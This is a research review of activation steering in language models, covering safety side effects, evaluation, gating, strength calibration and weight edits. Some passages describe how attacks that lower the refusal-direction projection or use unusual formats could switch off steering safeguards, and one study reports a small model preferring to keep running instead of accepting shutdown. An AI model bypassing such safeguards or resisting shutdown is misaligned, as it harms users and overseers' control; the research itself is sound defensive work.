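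Researchers disagree most about whether a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts a loss of refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites earlier work in which cosine similarity to that direction predicted the loss. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap for the features that caused harmful answers. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and the effect on refusal in any of their three models, and their confidence intervals rule out correlations above about 0.2.

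The studies measured slightly different things, which may explain part of their disagreement. Ong and colleagues tested refusal with borderline and harmless requests, not plainly harmful ones. A large overlap with the refusal direction may well be a warning sign, as with the compliance vector, but a small overlap is poor evidence that a vector is safe. Even in the earlier work that supports the overlap account, removing the refusal direction from a steering vector did not fully restore safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* instead learns a direction whose removal preserves both refusal and the vector's intended effect.

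### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

A multiple-choice test usually compares the scores of a few answers at a single token. If steering lowers the right answer's score but leaves it the highest, accuracy stays the same. A written answer depends on hundreds of tokens, and the model continues from any mistake it makes. Suppose steering adds a 0.1 percent chance of a serious mistake at each token. This would barely change accuracy on a one-token test, but over 1,000 tokens the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

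Harabor and colleagues noted this blind spot when they steered models with backdoors, and Raj measured it. Raj took the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on lost multiple-choice accuracy and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models solve in writing. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times that limit. Only 14 of the 56 settings showed a statistically significant fall individually, because Raj tested each on just 64 problems.

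Some steered models did not finish their answers. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 against refusal, 7 of 24 replies had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Steering towards hallucination had the same result in 5 of 24 replies. Multiple-choice tests cannot reveal this failure because the model writes only a letter.

The intended effect can disappear in written answers too. Raj excluded the prompts that led to endless replies, then had a judge model rate the answers to the remaining prompts from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour.

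| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended. Hallucination rose slightly whether the vector was added or subtracted, which suggests that steering disturbed the model generally more than it controlled hallucination, although nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ratings. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice results could have deployed a vector against hallucination that did not reduce it.

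### What an evaluation should measure

Yang and colleagues offer the broadest example of an evaluation, covering 23 methods and 15 measures. The table shows results for four of the methods on Gemma 2 2B. A judge model scored each quality from 0 to 2. In each cell, the first figure is for English prompts and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
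|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Steering that varies by token, every layer | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The difference-in-means vector kept its full effect in other languages, but its side effects more than doubled there. A developer who checked only the intended effect would conclude that the vector transferred perfectly.

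In both Gemma models tested, no form of activation steering expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without causing larger side effects on average. Even Heyman and Vandeputte's token-varying method, which had beaten prompting on AxBench, did not. The average weights eleven measures equally, and the methods rank differently on each, so a developer who cares mainly about one ability should look at the measure for that ability instead.

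Taken together, these studies suggest that an evaluation of a steering vector should cover:

- **The intended behaviour in written answers**, on inputs that played no part in choosing the vector, layer or strength.
- **Responses to harmful and harmless requests**, with separate counts for refusals, real answers and incoherent text.
- **Abilities that require extended writing**, such as worked mathematics or code that has to run, and whether answers come to an end.
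- **Relevance, fluency and length**, in every language and type of task that the system will handle.
- **Other behaviours that move easily in that model**, using forecasts to decide what to test first but not to skip tests.
- **The same measurements for a good prompt and for matched random vectors**, as baselines.

Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever a developer changes the vector, the layer or the strength.

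## When should steering switch on?

Constant steering imposes its side effects on every input, including those that needed no correction. A gate reduces this cost by steering only where it seems needed. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, give a general formula:

new activation = h + α g(h) v

Here g(h) is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. If it is always 1, steering is constant. When it is 0, the model runs unedited. Some gates only switch steering on and off, while others also vary its strength.

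### A threshold on similarity

Gates of this kind go back to conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST uses one vector to decide whether to steer and another to do the steering. The condition vector c comes from contrasting prompts of the targeted kind with other prompts. The behaviour vector v might be a refusal vector. In simplified form, the gate is:

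g(h) = 1 if similarity(h, c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

Because the two vectors are separate, a developer can use the same refusal vector with different conditions. One system might refuse requests for hate speech, and another might refuse everything except legal questions.

The threshold θ comes from labelled examples and may not suit other prompts. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim et al., 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, for which CAST's search procedure chose layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. Many harmless questions from two sets of maths problems exceeded the threshold, so CAST would have steered the model towards refusing them. By contrast, Latent Guard, which compares an activation with typical harmful and harmless examples, missed many harmful prompts.

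Kwon and colleagues propose a gate that averages the similarity over all L layers:

g = 1 if (1/L) × Σ cos(hₗ, rₗ) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The refusal vector rₗ for layer l is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful prompts it refused and on harmful prompts it answered. Because both groups of prompts are harmful, the vector should reflect refusal more than harmful content. Averaging across layers makes the gate less dependent on any single layer, and a threshold of zero needs no tuning. In the comparison, this gate separated the maths questions from the harmful prompts more consistently than the other two gates did.

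The gate measures how close the model already is to refusing, which is probably a weakness. Some successful attacks lower the projection onto the refusal direction, and such an attack could switch the gate off on the requests where added refusal would help most.

### When harmful requests are rare

Even when a gate is accurate, most of the requests it steers can be harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the gate catches 95 percent of those but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. The system would then steer 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones.

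| | Requests | Steered | Not steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 | 98,906 |

Only 8.7 percent of the steered requests are harmful. If b is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the gate catches, and f the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

harmful share of steered requests = cb / [cb + f(1 − b)]

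A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would hide the problem. With 100 of each, the same gate would steer 95 harmful prompts and 1 harmless one, so 99 percent of the steered prompts would be harmful. For even half of the steered prompts to be harmful in the system above, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

The gate is still far better than constant steering. If steering spoils one harmless answer in ten, constant steering spoils 9,990 answers and gated steering about 100. The harm from false alarms depends on the vector. With a refusal vector, the model turns away most of the 999 users flagged by mistake, while a vector that only makes the model more cautious may do them little harm.

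The false-alarm rate also depends on what people ask. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless requests are maths questions, and the gate wrongly steers 20 percent of them. False alarms then rise from 999 to 2,899, even though the gate is the same.

These figures assume one decision per request. A gate that checks every token has many more chances to make a mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per token, it would steer at least one token in about 10 percent of harmless 1,000-token replies. Steering a single token usually matters less than steering a whole reply, but developers should measure the false-alarm rate both per token and per reply.

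### Strength that varies with the activation

A hard threshold treats an activation just above θ in the same way as one far above it. A graded gate avoids this by turning a score into a strength. In DSAS, a method that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025, the output of a probe scales the steering vector. If the probe is a logistic classifier, the gate is:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, use the score itself as the strength. This is an affine function of the activation, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

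new activation = h + (w · h + b)v

Heyman and Vandeputte's token-varying method uses the same kind of score but sets negative values to zero. The table shows the strength each gate would apply for four scores, with α set to 1.

| Score, w · h + b | Threshold at 0 | Logistic | Affine | Affine, negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.05 | −3 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
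| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 3 | 3 |

The logistic gate never switches off completely. The affine gate can push in either direction, so it can correct an activation that already has too much of the behaviour, but it switches off only when the score is exactly zero.

Gurgurov and colleagues kept the steering directions fixed and trained only w and b, separately for each layer, on completions that showed the wanted behaviour. During training, they penalised strengths far from the best constant strength, because otherwise the gates tended towards applying no steering. In nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the gates scored 1.3 to 21.9 points higher than constant steering, averaged over languages and behaviours. They also beat prompting in seven of the nine models.

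The gap was wider when the researchers steered towards a language and a behaviour at once. The score in the next table runs from 0 to 100 and combines success at both with the relevance of the answer. The last column gives two Llama models' accuracy on general-knowledge and reasoning tests; accuracy without steering was 70.7 percent.

| Method | Language and behaviour | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
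| Prompt | 72.4 | – |
| Constant steering | 49.6 | 41.6% |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | – |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 | 63.9% |

Gates trained separately did worse because each received activations that the other had already changed, which had not happened in training. Training them together let each gate adjust to the other.

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of responding to context, because the constant method used one strength at every layer, while the learned gates could also set a different typical strength for each layer through b. Testing constant vectors with a separately trained strength at each layer would show how much of the gain came from these per-layer differences. Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments did include trained constant vectors. In them, varying the strength by token improved results further, but by much less than the better vectors did.

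The training data also contained no cases that called for no steering, so the gates learned how much to steer but not whether to steer. With a single behaviour, accuracy on the knowledge and reasoning tests still fell from 70.7 to 68.1 percent, though it fell further, to 62.3 percent, under constant steering.

### A gate for each dimension

All these gates change every number in the activation once they switch on. Fereidouni and colleagues add a decision for each number separately. Their first gate keeps only the dimensions that distinguish the unwanted behaviour from the wanted one. For dimension d, they estimate the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted example has a higher value than a randomly chosen wanted one:

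AUROC = P(unwanted value > wanted value)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the dimension carries no information about the behaviour. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps a dimension only if its AUROC is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The researchers calculate this once, before steering begins.

The second gate operates at every token. It models each dimension's values as two normal distributions, one for each kind of example, and steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted distribution. Suppose the unwanted values average 2 and the wanted values average 0, with equal spread. The boundary is then at 1, so the gate steers a value of 1.5 and leaves a value of 0.5 alone. The full edit is:

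new activation = h + α g(h) (m₁ ⊙ m₂(h) ⊙ v)

The masks m₁ and m₂ contain a 1 for each dimension to steer and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies vectors element by element. The gate g can be CAST's, DSAS's or any other.

The researchers tested the method on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They varied the steering strength and compared the methods while keeping the model's loss of ability within a fixed limit. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B.

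| Method | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% |
| CAST | 3.70% |
| CAST, first mask only | 2.78% |
| CAST, second mask only | 3.06% |
| CAST, both masks | 2.14% |
| DSAS | 3.52% |
| DSAS, both masks | 0.48% |

Fereidouni and colleagues credit most of the gain to the second mask, but the CAST results above don't clearly support this, since the first mask did slightly better by itself. The second mask mattered much more when the task was to keep the model from mentioning a concept such as football. On that task, CAST alone left Gemma with 64.7 percent of its original concept score. Adding the second mask reduced this to 46.4 percent, while adding the first raised it to 69.9 percent.

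The masks also change the steering direction. If v is (3, 4) and the gates exclude the first dimension, the model receives (0, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with v. The second mask can differ at every token, so a good result is evidence for the procedure, not for the original direction.

### Weaker steering on unfamiliar inputs

A gate can classify an input with high confidence even when the input resembles none of the examples used to build the gate. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (July 2026), Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues proposed reducing the steering strength in such cases. They had found that several strong methods improved truthfulness but substantially worsened performance on general knowledge and mathematics.

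Their method multiplies two factors. The first weakens steering when the activation x already points the right way. If μ is the direction from the unwanted examples to the wanted ones, and κ sets how sharply the strength changes, the factor is:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(2κ cos(x, μ)))

With κ = 2, an activation with a cosine of −0.3 gets a factor of 0.77, and one with a cosine of +0.3 gets 0.23.

The second factor depends on how familiar the input is. Two sums, A and B, measure how close x is to the unwanted and wanted examples. Each example contributes a weight times e^(−angle²/2b), where the angle is between x and the example, and b sets how quickly the contribution fades. The measure of unfamiliarity is:

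u(x) = −log[A(x) × B(x)]

Because the formula multiplies A and B, an input counts as familiar only if it is reasonably close to both groups. Dalili and colleagues compare the input's u with the u values of ordinary prompts for the task, which serve as reference prompts. If 950 of 1,000 reference prompts have a lower u, the input is at the 95th percentile of unfamiliarity, and the gate weakens steering or turns it off. On four models, the full method outperformed earlier methods in nearly all combinations of model and task, and largely preserved performance on unrelated tests.

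A gate that applies steering only when a request resembles its examples suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid side effects. It is riskier as a defence against attackers, whose prompts are often unusual. A harmful request in a strange format might resemble none of the examples, and the gate would then turn off the safeguard. A developer could send unfamiliar requests to another check, such as a separate classifier.

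### Capping as a gate

Activation capping needs no separate gate, because the projection p determines both whether to steer and how strongly. When p exceeds the threshold τ, capping reduces it by the excess, p − τ. Otherwise, it leaves the activation unchanged.

Lu and colleagues developed the method to counter persona drift, in which a chat model gradually stops behaving like its default assistant character. They found a direction that separated this character from others the model can play. Projections onto this direction stayed fairly stable in conversations about code but fell in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. Harmful replies were more likely when projections were lower.

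Lu and colleagues therefore raised projections only when they fell below a limit. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this roughly halved harmful replies to attacks that asked the model to play a character, with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

A direction used both to detect a behaviour and to change it must do both well, but earlier experiments showed that directions can be excellent at one and poor at the other. A harmful answer in an ordinary assistant's voice might never cross the limit, and harmless role-play could cross it. A separate gate can use whichever direction detects the problem best.

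### A gate written into the weights

Most gates need extra code that runs alongside the model. But a developer can build a gate into the weights if the steering strength is a weighted sum of the activations, with no constant or threshold.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra used such an edit to stop Qwen3.5-0.8B from getting stuck in loops. The edit changed 0.016 percent of the model's weights and raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The share of answers that hit the length limit before finishing fell from 93 to 33 percent.

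Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the algebra. The last step of a feed-forward network multiplies its inner activations, a, by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Now change the matrix by the product of a steering direction v and a second vector k:

(W + vkᵀ)a = Wa + (k · a)v

The edited network adds everything it added before, plus the vector v with a strength of k · a. The edit is therefore the same as steering along v with a strength linear in a. The added matrix, vkᵀ, is called rank-one because every column is a multiple of v. The vector k acts as the gate, although k · a can be negative.

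Astra set k using the weights. The network's output is a sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by one inner activation. From each column w that it edited, Astra subtracted α(v · w)v, where v is the direction associated with looping. Suppose W has the columns (3, 1) and (0, 2), v is (1, 0), and α is 1. The first column becomes (0, 1) and the second stays the same, so k is (−3, 0). If the inner activations a are (2, 1), the edit changes the output from (6, 4) to (0, 4). Steering gives the same output, because k · a = −6 and (6, 4) − 6 × (1, 0) = (0, 4).

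At α = 6, the edit reverses a column's contribution along v and makes it five times as large. Astra tried several versions at layers 15 and 19, each on a fresh set of maths problems.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns in each layer, α = 6 | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

The random direction is a weaker control than it may seem, because the size of the edit depends on how much the columns already write along the chosen direction. A random direction may have produced a much smaller change.

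Barry points out that choosing k is a problem in linear programming, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear limits. The method looks for the k with the smallest total size that meets two conditions:

k · a ≤ −δ on looping tokens

|k · a| ≤ ε on productive tokens

The first condition pushes looping text away from the loop direction by at least δ, and the second limits the effect on useful reasoning to ε. No k met every condition exactly, so the program penalised violations.

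| Edit | Changed weights | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own text | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

Keeping the same direction but choosing k better gave similar results with an eighth as many changed weights. Wang and colleagues also kept Astra's direction, but they trained the vector that sets its strength and improved on the original edit. Barry used a repetition detector to label looping and productive tokens in Qwen's own attempts. Astra's synthetic texts were a better source for the direction than these labelled tokens by only about 4 points on the two maths tests.

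An affine strength also requires adding a constant vector bv to the network's output. Thresholds and caps are not linear, so no single matrix edit can reproduce them. *Steer2Edit* generalises the linear case by converting existing steering vectors into rank-one edits across many components of a model, with input directions chosen so that each edit acts only on relevant inputs.

A gate in the weights can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), language models edited weaker models to perform new tasks. The sparsest edits changed a few feed-forward units and took effect only in certain contexts. They worked across different wordings of a task only when the editing model knew which wordings the test would use.

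### Where the selectivity comes from

If a gated system corrects the right inputs and leaves the others alone, the gate may account for all of its success. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) found evidence of this in agents that asked unnecessary questions. For example, a user might write "Ship the Sam draft now" when the workspace held only one draft for Sam, and the agent would ask which draft to ship. The study paired each clear request with an ambiguous one that had the same wording but different items in the workspace, so that asking was correct in the second case.

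The researchers trained two probes on activations at the last token of the prompt. One detected whether the request was ambiguous, and the other predicted whether the agent would ask. The gate combined them:

g = 1 if the request is clear and the agent is about to ask, and 0 otherwise

The researchers took the behaviour direction from the second probe. When the gate switched on, they set the projection onto that direction to a value typical of acting. They did this once, at that token, and then let the model continue.

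In three runs of 200 requests with Qwen2.5-3B, gated steering reduced total failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The agent lost only 2 to 4 of about 93 legitimate questions per run. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the results worse. Under the same gate, a random direction had no effect, and neither did a "style" direction, which was the difference in means between prompts that told the agent always to ask and prompts that told it never to ask.

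On these results alone, the behaviour direction looks special. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the style direction worked better. The researchers measured the burden on a simulated overseer who watched some of the requests:

burden = (requests watched + 2 × interventions) / all requests

Steering along the style direction reduced this burden by 89 percent, compared with 63 percent for the behaviour direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 in Gemma but only 0.05 to 0.12 in Qwen. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the selectivity comes from the gate, which switched on for the same inputs whichever direction they used, and that the best direction depends on the model. They advise developers to put effort into the gate and try several directions.

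A gate can make a crude steering direction look selective. Suppose an agent asks a question about each of 200 requests, 100 clear and 100 ambiguous, and a vector makes it act on all of them instead.

| Steering | Clear requests handled correctly | Ambiguous requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Constant | 100 | 0 |
| With a perfect gate | 100 | 100 |

The gated system handles every request correctly even though the vector carries no information about ambiguity. So a gated success shows that the gate can identify the right inputs and that the edit changes the model's behaviour on them, but not that the direction represents the distinction the gate draws. Other directions might work just as well.

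To learn more about the direction, researchers need to run other directions through the same gate and run the original direction without a gate. The other directions must be strong enough to make the test fair. In Zavattari and colleagues' experiments without a gate, the random direction failed, but it moved activations only slightly, so a larger random push might have worked. The style direction was the more informative control, and it revealed the difference between Qwen and Gemma.

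The gate only has to detect when to steer, so it can use a direction that a probe can read even if shifting activations along that direction doesn't change behavior. In both models, a probe could reliably read ambiguity from one such direction, although shifting activations along it almost never changed whether the agent asked.

The loss of legitimate questions seems small partly because the problem was so common. Without steering, between 43 and 48 percent of the test requests failed, so the gate had many chances to help. If unnecessary questions were rare, the harm from losing 2 to 4 percent of the legitimate ones could outweigh the benefit of the corrections.

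## How strong should steering be, and does the setting transfer?

A gate controls when steering is applied, but the developer still has to choose how strong it should be. Across several models and steering methods, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that as the strength increased, fewer answers lacked the intended concept but more were oversteered, so the success rate rose and then fell. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) used steering to make models overstate their confidence less. In most of its six combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence matched accuracy best at a moderate strength.

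### Why the effect rises and then falls

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this pattern for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering changes each token's score in proportion to α, but some scores rise faster than others. Suppose the scores of "the", "happy" and "ecstatic" start at 4, 2 and −2, and steering towards joy adds 0, α and 2α to them.

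| Strength | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| α = 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| α = 6 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "happy" peaks and then falls as "ecstatic" overtakes it. Most tokens follow a similar curve, and tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it. This creates a useful range of strengths in which the concept is likely but the model has not yet collapsed onto a few words. The strength at which a token peaks also depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

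The cost follows a different curve. Near zero, the model's average loss in predicting text from its training distribution grows with α²:

increase in loss ≈ cα², with c ≥ 0

The formula has no linear term in α because a fully trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Halving a small steering strength therefore cuts the increase in loss to about a quarter but the effect only to about half, which favours the smallest strength that works. Scores on a particular test can still improve, because the formula covers the average over all text. At very large strengths, the steering vector outweighs the rest of the activation, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw these patterns in eleven real models, with some exceptions where steered models produced strings of punctuation.

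### Units of strength

A coefficient has no meaning by itself, because activation lengths vary with the model, the layer and the prompt. The remedy is to express the push as a share of a typical activation's length. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, did this in a study of moral choices. Their prompts gave a model the role of a person with a good, bad or neutral past act, then a decision such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The steering vector d was the difference in means between good and neutral pasts. With ρ as the typical activation length (the root mean square over a prompt's tokens), they calculated

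κ = average of (length of d) / ρ

multiplier = η / κ

where η is the share the researcher wants. Here is the conversion for two invented models and a push of 10 percent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical activation length, ρ | 60 | 300 |
| Length of the steering vector | 3 | 9 |
| κ | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Multiplier for η = 0.10 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Length of the push | 6 | 30 |

A developer who reused model A's multiplier of 2 in model B would get a push of 18, only 6 percent of a typical activation there.

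The same share can have different effects in different models, though. At η = 0.10, steering raised the probability of the most moral choice by 17.1 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, 1.9 in OLMo 2 1B and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. The best share, chosen separately for each of eight models, ranged from 0.10 to 0.25. The unit therefore gives a sensible starting point, but finding the best share still requires a search in each model.

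The best strength also depends on how many tokens and layers are edited. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered a random fraction of tokens and found that the best strength rose as the fraction fell. Edits at several layers also add up. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) steered yes/no answers to questions about personality traits and beliefs. With full-size vectors at a fixed set of four layers, Llama 3 8B became 4.0 points less likely to give the intended answer, and the perplexity of its written explanations (how improbable another model finds the text) rose by 143. With each vector halved, the model became 10.1 points more likely to give the intended answer, and perplexity rose by only 3.2. A reported strength is therefore incomplete without the layers and token positions.

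### The smallest push that satisfies a probe

If a probe can read the unwanted behaviour, a short calculation gives the push that brings its reading down to any chosen level. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, start from a logistic probe:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w · h + b

They steer along the probe's own direction, v = w/|w|, where |w| is the length of w. Since w · v = |w|, adding αv changes the score to

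w · (h + αv) + b = s + α|w|

A target probability p₀ corresponds to a score of s₀ = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)). Setting s + α|w| equal to s₀ gives the strength:

α = (s₀ − s) / |w|

To remove a behaviour, the system applies this push only when the probability is above the target. This is the shortest push that reaches the target, because v is at right angles to the surface on which the probe's score is constant. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses the same rule for its own probes.

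Take the activation h = (5, 2, 4) from earlier, with w = (2, 2, 1) and b = −16. The length of w is 3 and the score is 18 − 16 = 2, a probability of 88 percent. A target of 10 percent means a score of −2.2, so

α = (−2.2 − 2) / 3 = −1.4

The push lowers the projection from 6 to 4.6, and would lower any other projection above 4.6 to the same value. The rule is therefore activation capping along the probe's direction, with a threshold chosen by probability.

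Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They trained one probe on activations sorted by the type of prompt and another only on cases where the model's reply matched the prompt's type. The table shows average toxicity scores from an automatic rater.

| Method | Llama 2 7B chat | Llama 2 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.181 | 0.415 |
| Activation Addition, fixed strength | 0.162 | 0.403 |
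| Calculated strength, probe sorted by prompt | 0.123 | 0.349 |
| Calculated strength, probe checked against replies | 0.088 | 0.396 |

The calculated strength did better in both models. But the table does not show how much of the gain came from the strength rule, because Activation Addition also used a different vector, built from pairs of prompts rather than from a trained probe.

The formula guarantees only the probe's reading after the edit. It works as a safeguard only if changing that reading also changes the model's behaviour, and on AxBench, steering with linear probes barely did so. In seven of the eight models that La Cava and Tagarelli tested, the layer they chose for steering was not the one where the moral history was easiest to read. If the probe's direction plays no part in a behaviour, the system will report a probability of 10 percent on every token while the model behaves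 as before. The formula also treats the probe's output as a true probability, and whether it is one depends on the probe's training data.

A developer can avoid the first problem by setting a behavioural target. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) chose a point at which an agent in a lottery game should switch between a risky and a safe option, then searched for the strength that produced it. It checked the probe's score only afterwards and found that it had moved in step. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) keeps a formula but reverses its aim by choosing the largest push that leaves the activation within the normal spread of examples with the desired behaviour. This limits off-manifold edits, but it too measures only activations.

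### The smallest step that passes a test

Another approach is to try several strengths on the input itself and look at the answers. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, gave a small model a choice between STOP, which accepts a shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. When a detector flags the prompt as being about shutdown and the model prefers KEEP, the system tries pushes of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the activation's own length. It accepts the first one that meets three conditions:

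- The preferred answer changes from KEEP to STOP.
- The probability of KEEP falls.
- The two valid answers together keep at least half of the total probability and lose no more than 2 percentage points of it.

If none qualifies, the model's original answer stands. Davaripour chose this policy from 160 candidates on 240 training scenarios and then froze it.

On new scenarios, the detector fired and the model preferred KEEP in 84 cases, and steering changed only 2 of them. Both were close calls, since the model already chose STOP when the two options appeared in the opposite order. Steering changed no answers on unrelated tasks, but the rule accepts so few edits that it had little opportunity to do harm.

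Because the rule checks the answer, it doesn't depend on a probe's direction having a causal role. But it needs the wanted answer as an input, and it may need five extra runs. A system given the letter that means STOP could simply output it, so the experiment is more informative about the selection rule than about a practical safeguard. With open-ended text, a judge would have to assess each attempt.

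### Feedback control

Feedback control adjusts steering strength while the model writes. A PID controller, standard in engineering, measures the difference between a reading and its target (the error) and responds to the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the change in the error (derivative). *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) argues that common steering methods use only the proportional part, which leaves a persistent error that adding the integral part removes.

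Bharadwaj (2025), in *Adaptive Activation Steering for Efficient LLM Reasoning via Closed-Loop PID Control*, used a controller to cut repetitive reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A classifier estimates the probability r that the current 24 tokens are redundant. With the error e = r − 0.5, the controller sets

new α = old α + 0.05e + I + D

where I is a running total of 0.001e, D is 0.001 times the change in e, and α must stay between 0 and 0.4. If r is 0.9 at the first update, e is 0.4 and α rises from 0 to 0.0208, of which the proportional term supplies 0.02. At a constant reading, α would reach its maximum after 17 updates.

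On 77 school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.7 to 89.6 percent (66 problems to 69), and the average answer shrank from 1,026 to 790 tokens. The shorter answers are the more convincing result, since a difference of three problems could easily be chance. Bharadwaj compared the controller only with no steering, so steering at a constant strength might have done as well. The system also made word choice less random as α rose, which could have affected both accuracy and length. The published algorithm updates α only when e exceeds 0.2. With these settings every such update raises α, so the controller cannot reduce the steering when the reasoning improves, though being able to do so is the main reason to use feedback.

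### Choosing layers for each input

Nelwan and Wicaksono kept the coefficient fixed and varied which layers they steered. Their vectors push towards "Yes" at some layers and "No" at others, depending on the question. For each input, one small model ranks the layers and another predicts which answer fits the trait. The system then adds up to five layers in ranked order and keeps the number that most increases the probability of the predicted answer.

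The selection matters because a fixed set of layers does more damage as it grows. Over 2,400 test evaluations, the fixed set with the best average effects turned 12 correct answers wrong with one layer and 249 with five. The five-layer set corrected only 228 wrong answers. Many inputs had little room to improve, because Llama already gave the intended answer with at least 99 percent probability on 42 percent of its inputs, and the other model, Aya Expanse 8B, did so on 80 percent.

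On inputs with room to improve, using the ranking to choose three layers per input achieved 93 percent of the gain from an exhaustive search in Llama and 66 percent in Aya. Most of that gain came from predicting the answer. Two fixed sets of three layers, one for each predicted answer, matched or beat the ranking in 19 of 24 comparisons.

The predicted answer was wrong in 82 evaluations, or 3.4 percent. A wrong prediction makes the system search for layers that favour the wrong answer, though it does not reverse the vector. At worst, this turned a few correct answers per hundred into wrong ones, and the net effect stayed positive for every trait and model. Nelwan and Wicaksono advise developers not to steer when the prediction is uncertain.

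Each mistake would do more harm in a system that did reverse the vector. If the right sign improves an answer by g, the wrong sign worsens it by g, and the system errs on a share q of inputs, the average gain is g(1 − 2q). At an error rate of 3.4 percent, the average gain is only about 7 percent lower than it would be with no errors, but users whose inputs the system misjudges get worse answers than the unsteered model would have given.

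### Why a setting fails elsewhere

One reason is that base rates can change. Suppose the probe in the worked example learned from equal numbers of good and bad cases, but only 1 case in 100 is bad in a new environment. If the activations within each group have the same distribution as before, the correct score is lower by log 99, or 4.6. Where the probe gives an 88 percent probability that a case is bad, the true probability is 7 percent. The formula would steer that activation strongly, even though the activation already meets the 10 percent target.

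Activations can shift even if base rates do not. If ordinary projections are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a cap at 3 affects 2.3 percent of tokens. If longer prompts or a new subject raise the mean to 2, the same cap affects 16 percent.

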